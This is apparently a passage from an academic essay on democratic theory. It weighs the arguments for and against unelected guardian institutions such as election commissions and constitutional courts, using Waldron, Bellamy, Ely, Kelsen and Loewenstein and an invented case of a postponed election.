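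Neither reason is about accountability to voters, and an episode in Roberts's own history is awkward for him on this point. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the second national bank, saying that it made the rich richer at the expense of farmers and labourers. He easily won re-election, and the bank lost its national charter. Roberts treats this as a costly error that helped to cause decades of financial panics. He may well be right about the economics. If so, an institution's good results can sometimes outweigh its lack of accountability to voters, and supporters of the FTC could make the same claim.

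Rodrik prefers loosening economic restraints before political ones, but the Court's two rulings together have kept the central bank's protection and put that of most other agencies in doubt.

### How much one vote can express

Jackson's supporters had other reasons to vote for him, so the election of 1832 was not a clear measure of what voters thought of the bank. Every presidential election has this problem, because one vote every four years covers thousands of decisions. A candidate can win even if, on each one, most voters disagree with that candidate.

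Suppose five people choose between candidates A and B, who differ on three questions. Each person votes for the candidate they agree with on more questions.

| Voter | Mergers | Product safety | Broadcasting | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | B, 3–2 | B, 3–2 | B, 3–2 | A, 3–2 |

In this invented example, candidate A wins the election even though three of the five voters prefer candidate B's policy on each question. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It means that a president who dismisses a commissioner over merger policy may not be carrying out what the majority wants on mergers, though the example cannot show how often the paradox occurs.

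This helps independent commissions less than it might seem to, because a commissioner for whom nobody voted has no better claim to know what the majority thinks. Defenders of presidential control also have a better argument, which is that voters can punish a bad record even if they did not approve each decision in advance. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." Under the old law a president could say, sometimes truthfully, that he did not control the FTC, an excuse that *Slaughter* removes.

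But blame restrains a president only if voters hear about a decision and care enough to change their vote, which is unlikely for most of what a trade regulator does. Commissioners from the opposing party are well placed to tell the public what an agency is doing wrong, but the FTC had only two members, both Republicans, when the Court ruled. The president also has to face voters again. Trump fired Slaughter in his second term, and the Constitution bars him from being elected to a third. Voters can still punish his party, which gives them more power than they have over a commissioner with a fixed term.

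### When the president needs checking

The argument from blame is weakest when an agency's work affects the president's own electoral chances. Members of the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the rules on campaign money, never had written protection against dismissal, but Gorsuch notes that they were independent in practice until *Slaughter*. A president who can fire them can influence how strictly they enforce the law against the president's own party and its opponents. The United States has some protection against the worst abuses because the states run elections and count the votes. In a country where a national commission counts the votes, a president with the same power could do far more damage.

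Gorsuch worried about the combined powers that presidents now control. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, he wrote, but perhaps not a hostile FTC rule, a workplace-safety hearing and a prosecution as well. He mentioned the regulator's head, who in September 2025 objected to a television host's remarks and told broadcasters that they could do this "the easy way or the hard way". The agency was still nominally independent then, nine months before *Slaughter*, but that did not prevent this, since an official who already agrees with the president does not need to be threatened with dismissal.

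Gorsuch wrote that accountability to voters is a good thing but "cannot be the only thing." He would return lawmaking to Congress and the judging of disputes to the courts, so that presidents control less. This would reduce the danger to private companies, but it would not help much with campaign-finance enforcement or corruption inquiries. The president would still decide whom to investigate and sue, because that counts as executive work under the majority's definition.

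### What an American fourth branch would need

The ruling's reach is not yet clear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was exceptionally broad, and the newspaper reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not settle how the ruling applies to lower-ranking officers or to specialist courts such as the Tax Court.

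The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still take powers back from the agencies, forbid them to act without a minimum number of members, or require more than a simple majority for their decisions. A supermajority requirement could give the minority party's commissioners a veto. A president might respond by firing them and leaving their seats empty, and a minimum-membership rule would then stop the agency from working at all. The president can also veto any such law, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to recover powers it delegated by simple majorities.

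None of this would create officials with executive power whom the president could not dismiss. Creating them would probably take a constitutional amendment, even for a new AI regulator with powers like the FTC's. The exceptions are the Fed and any other bodies the Court may exempt. An amendment usually requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states.

A constitutional amendment would fully answer the legal argument. Roberts objected that commissioners exercise "the President's power, not their own", and an amendment could give them power of their own. It would also have much broader democratic approval than a statute. But voters who disliked what the new branch did would still have nobody to vote out. South Africa's rule for dismissing its Public Protector only partly solves this problem. Elected legislators make the decision, but it takes a two-thirds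 vote, so the governing party may need its opponents' support.

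## The political constitutionalist case for leaving disputes to elected legislatures

Political constitutionalism is the view that elections and legislatures, not courts or other unelected bodies, should settle constitutional disagreements. Its supporters need not want a stronger president, and they have their own reason to object to *Slaughter*, because judges overruled Congress in that case. Their complaint is more modest than the populist one, since they can accept that judges are honest, able and committed to people's rights. They argue that other citizens are also committed to those rights but disagree about what they require, and have an equal claim to decide.

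The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*. He argues against "strong" judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a law that an elected legislature has passed. His argument does not cover the weaker British system, in which judges can declare that a law violates human rights but the law stays in force unless elected politicians change it. It also does not cover courts that make officials obey the law.

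### A society that disagrees in good faith

Waldron's conclusion is conditional on four assumptions about a society:

- Its legislature works reasonably well. All adults can vote for it, and people are willing to correct unfairness in how it represents them.
- Its courts are independent and also work reasonably well.
- Most citizens and officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
- They nevertheless disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights are.

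The argument depends mainly on the assumption that people disagree about rights in good faith. Two people can both value free speech and disagree about whether a ban on racist speech violates it. A bill of rights will not settle the matter, because its drafters usually chose words vague enough for both to accept. Nor does it help to say that the legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, since the two people disagree about whether it does. They need a procedure that both can accept, whoever loses.

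There are two kinds of reason for choosing a procedure. An outcome-related reason is that the procedure tends to produce the right answers. A process-related reason is that certain people are entitled to decide, whether or not they decide well. For example, a parent may be entitled to decide whether to punish a child even if a stranger would judge better.

### Whether judges give better answers

Defenders of courts often argue that courts reach better decisions about rights because judges see how a law affects a particular person, work from the text of a bill of rights and have to give reasons. Waldron doubts that these are advantages. He argues that by the time a case reaches a supreme court, advocacy groups have often picked the plaintiff to suit a general argument. Judges then give so much attention to the text and earlier rulings that they say little about the moral question.

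The main example is abortion. *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion in the United States in 1973, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Only a few paragraphs of the opinion's roughly fifty pages dealt with the moral importance of reproductive choice or the status of the fetus. When the British House of Commons debated a bill to liberalise abortion in 1966, members discussed these questions for about a hundred pages of the official record, and even opponents of the bill praised how the House had listened to them.

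This compares an unusually good debate with a ruling that even some of its supporters thought badly reasoned. The British parties had also let their members vote as they wished, which they seldom do. Still, the debate is good evidence that legislators can discuss rights seriously. And courts can get rights wrong by striking laws down as well as by upholding them. Waldron notes that American courts struck down some 170 laws on labour relations and working conditions between 1880 and 1935.

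Waldron concludes that the outcome-related reasons are inconclusive. The Canadian legal scholar Allan Hutchinson (2009) thinks even this concedes too much, because if nobody can reliably tell which answer about rights is correct, a claim that one institution gives better answers must depend on a view about who should decide. That may be true of hate speech, but not of everything oversight bodies do, since a vote count, for instance, has a correct answer.

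A mathematical argument about outcomes also supports legislatures. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any one member. The advantage grows with the size of the group. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of nine judges will be right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 501 legislators almost always. Even if each judge were right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of the nine would be right about 98 per cent of the time, still less often than the legislators.

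Waldron mentions Condorcet's jury theorem as a possible reason for judges to decide by majority vote, and points out that it would favour legislatures even more because they are larger. But legislators who follow a party line do not judge independently, so 501 of them may amount to two or three opinions. And if each legislator is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse.

### Why equal votes matter

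The process-related reasons are more one-sided. A citizen who has lost an argument about rights may want to know why she should accept the result. She may ask why these people got to decide, and why the ones who agreed with her did not count for more.

If a legislature decided, both questions have decent answers. She had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and majority voting gives her view the most weight it can have if all views are to count equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. A rule that requires two-thirds to change a law does not treat both options alike, because it favours keeping the law as it is. This counts against entrenchment, which nearly every guarantor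 institution depends on.

A supreme court's decision is harder to justify to a citizen who disagrees with it than a legislature's. Elected politicians chose the judges, so she had some influence over who they were, but far less than she had over the legislature. The judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but because they do not represent citizens, they lack the legislators' claim to an equal vote on behalf of people who are entitled to one. Waldron calls final review by courts "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement".

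The usual objection is that majorities may tyrannise minorities. Waldron replies that losing a vote is not tyranny. He distinguishes the people who win a vote from the people whose interests are at stake in it. In disputes about abortion these groups do not match, since many men and many women are on each side. The danger comes when they match, as when white legislators outvote black ones to preserve white privileges. This should be uncommon in a society that takes rights seriously.

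### Domination and party competition

In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), the political theorist Richard Bellamy reaches a similar conclusion from the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not living at the mercy of another person's will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Bellamy thinks citizens are in a milder version of this position when judges who do not answer to them can impose a contested view of their rights. He considers this domination even if the judges' view is sensible, because citizens cannot make the judges take their views into account.

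Bellamy argues that majority rule and elections between competing parties protect rights better than courts do and are sufficient on their own. A governing party that might lose the next election has to think about people outside its core support, and most majorities are coalitions of minorities. Suppose three groups have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the vote. Any two can form a majority, so the group left out may later be a useful partner, and a prudent government will not treat it too harshly. But if one group has 60 per cent and always votes together, it never needs the others and loses this reason for restraint.

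Bellamy (2022), in *Anti-system Politics and the Thin Constitution*, applies this reasoning to populism. As centre-left and centre-right parties converged on market policies, central banks and courts helped put those policies beyond voters' reach. After the 2008 financial crisis, there were even moves to write balanced budgets into European constitutions. Bellamy therefore considers populists' grievance about unresponsive government legitimate, but does not want them to take over the constitution in turn. Bellamy recommends better electoral rules, more power for regions and cities, and political institutions that balance one another.

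Bellamy adds that courts are "more easily captured" than these political checks, which have often been the basis of successful resistance to governments that undermine democracy. Cole and Schofer's figures do not support this claim about legislatures, whose checks weakened under populists about as fast as those of courts, or faster. They do not cover regional governments or electoral systems, so Bellamy may still be right about those.

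### From rights to the structure of government

Waldron and Bellamy wrote mainly about courts and rights, whereas many guarantor institutions protect the workings of government. In *Judicial Review Without Rights* (2008), the Australian constitutional lawyer Adrienne Stone argues that the democratic objection also raises problems for courts that enforce the structure of government, such as federalism and the separation of powers. She thus challenges the view that structural disputes are more suitable than rights disputes for unelected bodies to decide.

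American federalism is a good example. As Waldron points out, everyone accepts that relations between the states and the national government have changed greatly since the eighteenth century. People disagree about what the new relations should be, and the constitutional text does not settle the question, so the justices vote on it. The same is true of *Slaughter*, in which the justices disagreed about what the words "executive Power" imply.

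A national legislature can decide a question of rights, such as abortion, for all the citizens who disagree about it. But when a state legislature and the national one disagree about a question of structure, such as which of them has the power to act, leaving the matter to "the legislature" does not settle which one should decide, because voters elected both.

Elections raise another difficulty, because a parliamentary majority owes its position to the rules it would be judging. Waldron argues that democratic principles still apply to such questions. If a body that excluded women decided how elections should work, women could still complain of their exclusion. This is a fair reply to the view that equal votes stop mattering when the subject is voting, but it does not show that the present winners should decide alone.

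### Five jobs for an oversight body

In a footnote, Waldron concedes that majority voting is the wrong way to decide some things. If someone has to go overboard from a crowded lifeboat, the passengers should not vote on who, though they could fairly vote on a general rule, such as whether to draw straws. This distinction is useful for thinking about oversight bodies, because each of their jobs combines a general rule with decisions about particular people, parties or places.

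| Job | General rule | Particular decision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Which marks make a ballot valid | Whether this ballot is valid |
| Drawing districts | How equal in population districts must be | Where this boundary runs |
| Disqualifying candidates | Which convictions bar a person from standing | Whether this candidate has one |
| Investigating ministers | Which gifts a minister may accept | Whether this minister broke the rule |
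| Banning parties | Whether bans are allowed, and on what grounds | Whether this party meets the test |

The argument for legislatures is weakest when the dispute is about counting votes. How many valid ballots each candidate received is a question of fact, and an equal vote is worth little unless somebody counts it honestly. Legislatures have sometimes judged disputed elections themselves, as the British House of Commons did until 1868, when Parliament gave the job to judges. A political constitutionalist can approve of that reform, because an elected parliament made it and could reverse it. But deciding whether voters must show identity documents means weighing fraud against the risk of turning away eligible people. Waldron's objection would apply in full to a commission that introduced such a rule on its own authority.

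Whoever draws electoral districts has to weigh equal population, local ties and fair representation for minorities, and reasonable people weigh these differently. That disagreement is a reason to let elected legislators decide, but they would be choosing their own voters. Suppose 500 people vote in five equal districts, 300 for party A and 200 for party B. If three districts each contain 60 B voters and the other two contain 10 each, B wins by three seats to two. A's supporters cast equal votes and the legislature decides by majority, but that majority represents a minority of voters, so equal votes and majority rule no longer give the losing side a reason to accept its decisions.

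Waldron calls American districting "disgraceful" but observes that the courts have scarcely dared to intervene. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear complaints about partisan districting. Waldron also argues that legislators can sometimes reform the system that elected them. He cites New Zealand, whose parliament legislated in 1993 to replace winner-takes-all districts with proportional representation, though voters made the final decision in a referendum and share the credit. A legislature could also set the criteria for a map and let a commission draw it, which would make it harder for legislators to predict whom the criteria would help.

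The democratic objection to letting unelected officials disqualify candidates depends largely on how the legislature words the rule. Checking a candidate's age or criminal record takes little judgement, but deciding whether a candidate has "integrity", or is loyal to the constitution, is a contested value judgement that voters could have made for themselves, so the objection applies almost unchanged. Giving the decision to legislators would be no better, because they would be voting on their rivals. The best answer is probably to write narrow rules and let ordinary courts apply them.

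**Investigating ministers.** Waldron accepts that courts can hold the executive to the law, even when a minister has an electoral mandate. He also accepts official warnings that elected politicians are free to ignore. In New Zealand, the attorney general must tell parliament when a bill appears to violate rights, but parliament may pass it anyway. An investigator who only publishes findings also leaves the decision to elected politicians. Legislators can investigate ministers too, but the minister's party often controls the inquiry, as it did when South Africa's parliament cleared Zuma. The democratic objection is stronger if the investigator treats an unwise policy as misconduct or can order a remedy.

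Whether a democracy should ban parties that would abolish it is among the most contested political questions. A legislature therefore has a good claim to decide whether bans should exist and on what grounds, but not to choose which parties to ban, since a majority could then outlaw its opponents. Bans are especially awkward for Bellamy, who relies on party competition to protect everything else. A consistent political constitutionalist might prefer that nobody have the power to ban parties, and that the state deal with violent parties by prosecuting violence.

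### Legislators with a stake in the result

The analogy with abortion fails because all five jobs can affect who holds power. Legislators' votes on abortion do not closely follow their personal stakes, but a governing party can win a parliamentary vote on electoral rules and gain from the result at the expense of the parties it outvoted. Waldron treats this overlap between winners and beneficiaries as a cause for concern, and says the core argument no longer applies where it is endemic. It probably is endemic with electoral rules. Defenders of unelected guardians start from this conflict of interest. One of them, the American lawyer John Hart Ely, wanted courts to keep the political process open.

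Waldron replies to the maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause by arguing that somebody must have the final word, and whoever has it will be ruling on the acceptability of their own view. This is a good reply when only an opinion is at stake. It is weaker when the decision-maker could lose a seat in parliament, because an election commissioner who rules on a boundary normally has no seat to lose.

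Even where the core argument fails, an unelected body should decide only if it would do better than the legislature in that particular country. Judges who share the legislature's prejudices will not help. Waldron points out that the case for judges as protectors of unpopular minorities assumes that sympathy for those minorities is strongest among elites. If ordinary voters are more sympathetic, elected institutions may protect minorities better. Waldron also speculates that American state legislators may become careless when a court has the final say, since they can leave the difficult questions to it, but he does not claim to know how true this is.

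The assumptions can also fail for reasons other than prejudice. In *An Obsolete Separation of Powers?*, a review of Waldron's later work, Roussin (2017) notes that Waldron allows for judicial review where the executive dominates a single-chamber parliament. That concession could apply to many countries. Where party leaders control their members' careers, a parliamentary vote may be little more than a cabinet decision, and the large deliberative assembly that the argument assumes hardly exists.

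### Other sources of democratic legitimacy

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, shares Bellamy's idea of freedom but is much more favourable to unelected bodies. He argues that elections give citizens something like authorship of their laws, but that citizens also need to act as editors, who can contest particular decisions and get a proper hearing. His *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) recommends giving some decisions to commissions outside the direct influence of elected representatives. The commissions would have to justify their decisions under strict guidelines accepted by all sides of politics, and would face a public outcry if they could not.

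To test whether a decision dominates the people who lose by it, Pettit has also proposed asking whether they can blame their loss on bad luck rather than somebody's ill will. In election disputes this test favours an independent body, because a candidate who loses a recount run by neutral officials can more easily blame bad luck than one who loses by a vote of the winner's party.

Political constitutionalists can make two replies to Pettit. First, guidelines that every party accepts are likely to be vague. If all parties endorse "fair representation" but disagree about what it means, the commission ends up choosing between their views. Second, contestation is less equal than voting because it takes time, money and often lawyers. Waldron says that people tend to turn to the courts when they want their opinions to have more weight than elections would give them. Both replies are stronger against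 a commission that makes policy on crime or broadcasting than against one that counts votes.

Bellamy also accuses Pettit of caring more about just outcomes than about whether the institution had the right to decide. The Irish legal scholar Tom Hickey (2022), in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, agrees that the right to decide should come first, but argues that critics are largely wrong to think that defenders of judicial review disagree. Hickey (2024), in *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in ‘Neo-Elyian’ Clothing)*, nevertheless warns judges against choosing whichever result they think would best protect democracy. The same warning applies to election commissions, whose decisions are much easier to defend when they enforce a spending limit than when they ask which result would be healthiest for the country.

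The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon argues more broadly in *Democratic Legitimacy* (2011) that elections are not the only democratic source of authority. An election produces a majority, but a democratic government is supposed to act for everyone. Independent authorities can help by being impartial, which means that no party or group owns them and they favour nobody. Constitutional courts can add what Rosanvallon calls reflexivity by making today's majority consider principles the community adopted earlier and people the majority might overlook. On this view, an election commission needs no special justification for being unelected, but it must keep showing that it is impartial.

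A political constitutionalist can accept that impartiality matters but deny that it settles disagreements about values. A judge with nothing to gain still needs an opinion about hate speech, and an equally impartial judge may hold the opposite one. Impartiality is most useful where people already agree on the standard, as they largely do about how to count ballots.

A different reply to reflexivity resembles the old idea that a people can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Waldron thinks this makes sense as protection against an aberration such as panic, but not against a genuine change of mind. Cancelling an election the government expects to lose looks like an aberration, while lowering the voting age looks like a change of mind. But an unelected body with the power to block the first could often block the second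 as well.

Roussin worries about the opposite danger, that if citizens or their representatives can redefine rights whenever they like, there may be no fundamental law left to set the rules for ordinary politics. Political constitutionalists can accept this risk for many rights, because a later majority can restore what an earlier one took away. Rodrik's argument about political restraints implies that this reasoning does not extend to fair elections.

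Political constitutionalists could accept an independent election commission under an ordinary statute, much like those in Britain, Canada and Australia. The legislature would set the general rules and the commission would apply them. Legislators who disliked the results could change the law openly and answer for it at the next election. But that election would take place under the changed rules. One solution is to delay any change until after the election, as the American constitution does with changes to the pay of members of Congress. Voters could then judge the change before anyone benefited from it. However, a majority that can repeal the delay by ordinary vote will do so when it matters most, so even this modest safeguard needs some entrenchment.

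## The case that unelected guardians protect democracy

An entrenched rule about elections needs somebody to enforce it against the party in power. Defenders of guarantor institutions have four main arguments for giving that job to unelected officials. These overlap but justify different amounts of power, and one of them, militant democracy, would let an unelected body do things that the others rule out.

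An invented case helps to tell them apart. A constitution requires a parliamentary election at least every four years, except in a "grave emergency", which it does not define. It puts an independent commission in charge of the vote. Two months before the deadline, the governing party has 55 per cent of the seats but is far behind in the polls. It passes a law postponing the election for a year, citing recent floods. The commission finds no grave emergency and orders the election to go ahead on time.

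### Protecting the process and leaving the result alone

John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) starts from the idea that democracy has preconditions. If women cannot vote, for example, a legislature's decisions are less democratic. Ely wanted judges to protect these preconditions and leave everything else to elected politicians, an approach known as representation reinforcement.

Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, distinguish two failures that Ely thought judges should correct. In the first, the "ins" change the rules to keep the "outs" out. In the second, a majority is so prejudiced against a minority that it ignores interests the two groups share. Ely could therefore defend the Supreme Court's 1960s rulings that made electoral districts equal in population. He could also reject *Roe v. Wade* and the earlier rulings against labour laws, because he thought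 the judges in those cases had imposed their own values.

The postponed election is an easy case for Ely because the governing party is using its power over the rules to stay in office, and the commission's order leaves voters free to re-elect that party. By the same argument, the commission must not delay an election on the grounds that it expects the winner to ruin the economy.

Ely's argument needs two premises: that officials can protect the democratic process without choosing between outcomes, and that unelected officials will do this better than elected ones. Critics attacked the first almost immediately. To protect minorities from prejudice, a judge must decide which laws are prejudiced, and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman remarked that "One person's 'prejudice' is, notoriously, another's 'principle.'" The same difficulty affects the rules of voting. If the floods had driven a tenth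 of the electorate into camps far from their polling stations, an election on time would exclude many of them, and a delay would leave everyone under a government whose term had run out. The commission would have to decide which of these harms to the process was worse.

It is also unclear how far judges would have to go in removing obstacles to political participation. Doerfler and Moyn point out that unpredictable working hours and a lack of childcare keep people out of politics too. A judge who tried to remove every such obstacle would have to reorganise much of the economy.

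These examples show that the boundary is blurred, but some cases are still clearly inside it. Rosalind Dixon, an Australian constitutional scholar, accepts that Ely underestimated disagreement about what democracy requires. In *On Responsive Judging* (Dixon 2024), she identifies a "democratic minimum core" that most reasonable theories of democracy share: regular, free and fair elections between several parties, political rights, and the checks needed to preserve both. A party that postpones an election because it expects to lose violates this core on almost any theory. A dispute over identity documents at polling stations is much harder to settle this way.

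Doerfler and Moyn think Ely's second premise is the weaker one. Ely wrote that "our elected representatives are the last persons we should trust" with the rules of democracy, and preferred judges because they had no seats to lose. But judges can care a great deal about which party wins. In 1883 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law protecting black Americans from discrimination, and in recent years it has left partisan districting alone while striking down laws meant to protect voting rights. In North Carolina, Republican legislators reduced the new governor's control over the state elections board after their party lost the governorship in 2016. The state's supreme court struck down their law in 2018, with its four Democrats in the majority and its three Republicans dissenting.

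In a large exception, dozens of judges appointed by both parties rejected Donald Trump's attempts to overturn the result of the 2020 American presidential election. Judges may side with their allies less often when the rule is clear and the evidence is thin. If so, Ely's argument is strongest for plain violations such as the postponement, and weaker for districting disputes, which take up more of American courts' time.

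### Why a majority cannot judge its own elections

Montesquieu's theory of three branches left the legislature and the executive to restrain each other, but political parties weakened that arrangement. Tushnet (2021), in *Why a Fourth Branch?*, argues that a legislature will not investigate a threat to the constitution from an executive of its own party, and will exaggerate one from an executive of the other party. An executive treats the legislature the same way. Doerfler and Moyn cite research that found the US Congress has examined presidents of its own party only lightly. They use it to suggest that judges, too, will protect their political allies, but it is also good evidence for Tushnet's argument.

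Tushnet builds on Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who drafted his country's constitution after the First World War. It created the first European constitutional court with the power to strike down laws. *Kelsen’s Argument for Constitutional Review* (2026) reconstructs his reasoning as follows:

1. Some constitutions put conditions on legislation that an ordinary majority cannot change.
2. A law that breaks those conditions remains valid, and officials will go on enforcing it, until somebody with the authority to do so annuls it.
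3. If only the legislature can annul the law, it may ignore the conditions or interpret them as it likes.
4. So anyone who wants the conditions to have legal effect should want a separate body that can annul laws.

In the example, without such a body, the four-year limit would stay in the constitution but the election would not take place. Kelsen's argument is conditional, and gives no reason to reject the view that parliament should be free to set election dates. It also does not assume that judges understand rights better. Kelsen believed in majority rule and thought a community should settle its basic commitments through democratic politics.

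Tushnet's argument, too, can succeed even if the guardians aren't unusually wise. Suppose 100 governments facing defeat claim an emergency to delay an election, and only 20 of the emergencies are real. If their parliamentary majorities approve every claim, they are wrong 80 times. A mediocre commission that misjudges a quarter of the cases is wrong 25 times. But a commission that always agrees with the government is also wrong 80 times, and it makes each delay look neutral.

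The argument's main limit is that it disqualifies the governing party without showing that the commission is qualified. Commissioners may want another term or sincerely prefer the party that appointed them. The argument could also justify handing almost all of government to unelected bodies if every electoral motive counted as a conflict of interest. Politicians hope to win votes with tax cuts and new hospitals, but their interest in election rules and corruption inquiries is direct and personal. The argument is therefore best confined to the political side of Rodrik's line between political and economic restraints.

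### Binding a later majority

Defenders of precommitment rely more on when a decision was made than on who is biased. They argue that a people knows its future governments will be tempted to break certain rules, so it binds them in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. The argument requires that the people could foresee the temptation, that their earlier decision still has authority, and that someone the tempted party does not control can enforce it. The American legal scholar Issacharoff (2019), in *Judicial Review in Troubled Times*, compares a court in this position to a central banker who resists partisan demands for unsustainable short-term gains.

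A fixed deadline for elections exists mainly to constrain governments that want to delay them, so the constitution's drafters foresaw this kind of postponement. But they did not decide what counts as a grave emergency. When the commission rules that these floods do not qualify, it uses its own judgement and cannot attribute the whole decision to an earlier generation.

The more familiar objection is that Ulysses tied himself up, whereas constitution-makers tie up their descendants. Thomas Jefferson put this to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and proposed that constitutions and laws should expire after that. Jon Elster, the political theorist who did much to popularise the comparison with Ulysses, later accepted that constitution-makers are often trying to bind other people. Hirschl's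 threatened elites would be an example. Electing the guardian would not remove the problem because, as Tushnet notes in *For Constitutionalism* (2023), the underlying conflict is between entrenchment and what the present majority wants.

Ely shared Jefferson's worry about one generation binding the next. Dorf (2005), in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust*, reports Ely's view that even a supermajority today has no right to put its fundamental values beyond the reach of future legislatures. Ely thought a good constitution should deal almost entirely with procedure. His position partly answers the problem of consent, because a rule that requires regular elections lets each generation choose its own government. Postponing an election would bind people without their consent, by keeping them under a parliament that an earlier electorate chose. This defence does not extend to a clause that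 permanently forbids budget deficits or establishes a religion.

The problem returns when a majority is large enough to amend the constitution. In 1999 Taiwan's National Assembly, which then had the power to make amendments, voted to extend its members' terms by about two years. The constitutional court annulled the amendment in March 2000. Issacharoff cites Taiwan as a place where judges stopped officeholders from escaping the voters, and the result is hard to regret. But Taiwan's constitution listed no unamendable provisions. The judges inferred that some existed, so they were enforcing a commitment that nobody had expressly made. The assembly also never faced the election it had tried to delay. Within weeks of the ruling, it amended the constitution again and gave up most of its powers.

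### Courts in a damaged democracy

Issacharoff's main reply to Waldron and Bellamy is that they assume a legislature that works well. Economists who generally trust markets still accept regulation when a market fails, for instance because firms collude, and Issacharoff asks whether there is an equivalent for democracies. He proposes three kinds of judicial intervention, each harder to justify than the last. Judges may stop officeholders from evading elections, protect the habits of negotiation and compromise on which democratic institutions depend, or step in when the state has become incapable of governing. The third kind carries the greatest risk that judges will replace politicians.

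The order to hold the election on time is the least controversial kind of intervention. If the government had also neglected the flooded districts, a court that took charge of relief work would be making the most controversial kind. Issacharoff resists going that far. He disagrees with Luís Roberto Barroso, a Brazilian judge who argued that special interests permanently distort elected politics and that the courts may be the only branch to escape them. If Barroso were right, the exception for a failing democracy would apply nearly everywhere.

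Dixon answers that courts should vary the strength of their intervention. Under what she calls responsive judicial review, judges should act firmly when there is a real and immediate threat to the democratic minimum core. In other cases, they may still correct legislators who failed to foresee a law's effects or neglected to make a change that most voters want, but their rulings should usually be narrow and leave room for a political response. Dixon warns that if courts do more, legislators may leave constitutional questions to judges, and powerful politicians may retaliate.

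On this approach, a court should firmly support the commission's order. Dixon would allow the court to delay a ruling's effect if the risk of a backlash were equally pressing. Delay can be sensible when a government needs time to rewrite a law, but it is awkward here because each month gives the governing party part of what it wanted. Dixon also says the theory suits only courts with some independence, political support and power to grant remedies. Where one party already holds most of the power, a court may have to settle for smaller tasks, such as preventing arbitrary treatment of individuals.

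### Excluding the enemies of democracy

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of people who would use them to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, named it. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power and hardly a philosophy, and that fascists had learned to avoid coups and to use free speech, elections and seats in parliament to make democracy unworkable. He blamed democrats for being too legalistic to "exclude from the game parties that deny the very existence of its rules".

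This argument depends on unelected officials more than the others do, because a governing party cannot be left to choose which rivals to ban. The political theorist Schupmann counts a constitutional court with final authority among the doctrine's three basic features, along with limits on political rights and constitutional provisions that nobody may amend. Katz (2022) adds a bureaucratic layer of protection that includes election monitors, ombudsmen and inspectors general.

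In the example, a militant democrat might want more than an election held on time. If the postponement was a step towards ending elections, the governing party could win and try again. The commission might therefore bar the party or its leader from standing. This would take away a choice that the commission's first order had protected.

Kelsen rejected this. In 1932, with the Nazis close to power in Germany, he wrote that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He did not change his mind after the Nazis persecuted him. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026) finds four reasons in his work. He thought that all value judgements are fallible, so the state should give every political opinion equal regard. He also thought that the majority should decide even if it decides badly, that compromise between majority and minority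 would moderate extreme demands, and that every position should have the chance to compete openly for support. Kelsen would let the state punish violence but not opinions, though he admitted that the line between spreading ideas and preparing a coup is hard to draw.

The inventor of the constitutional court could consistently oppose militant democracy, because a court that annuls the postponement returns the decision to the voters, while a ban on the governing party removes one of their options.

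Loewenstein's survey of Europe contains evidence on both sides. Czechoslovakia dissolved its German National Socialist party, but a successor under another name won more votes than any other party in 1935 and took 44 seats, one fewer than the leading government party. In Belgium the fascist Rexists won 21 seats in 1936. When their leader forced a by-election the following April, the government parties united behind the prime minister, who beat him heavily. These cases suggest that a ban may fail and that an election may defeat an extremist party without one. But Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, offers Finland as an example of what firm measures could achieve. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* cites more recent studies which found that such measures do more harm than good.

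Somebody also has to decide who threatens democracy, and this has become harder. Many of the fascists Loewenstein wrote about wore uniforms and had private armies. Huq and Ginsburg (2019) describe a process in which competitive elections, political rights and the rule of law all erode gradually. A party that postpones one election by a year may intend to abolish elections or may only hope that its polling will improve. A commission that acts early relies on a prediction of the party's intentions, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late. Sincere democrats can also misjudge the threat. Loewenstein called proportional representation the "gravest mistake of the democratic ideology" because it helped extremists into parliament, yet many stable democracies use it today.

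Milder measures reduce the harm done by a mistake. In January 2024 Germany's constitutional court cut off public funds and tax breaks to Die Heimat, a small far-right party, without taking it off the ballot. If such a decision were wrong, it would be unfair to the party, but its supporters could still vote for it.

### Working best where least needed

A governing party determined to stay in power may ignore the commission's order. The commission cannot make the finance ministry release money for the election, and it has no police to guard the polling stations. A government that respects such orders would probably not have postponed the election in the first place.

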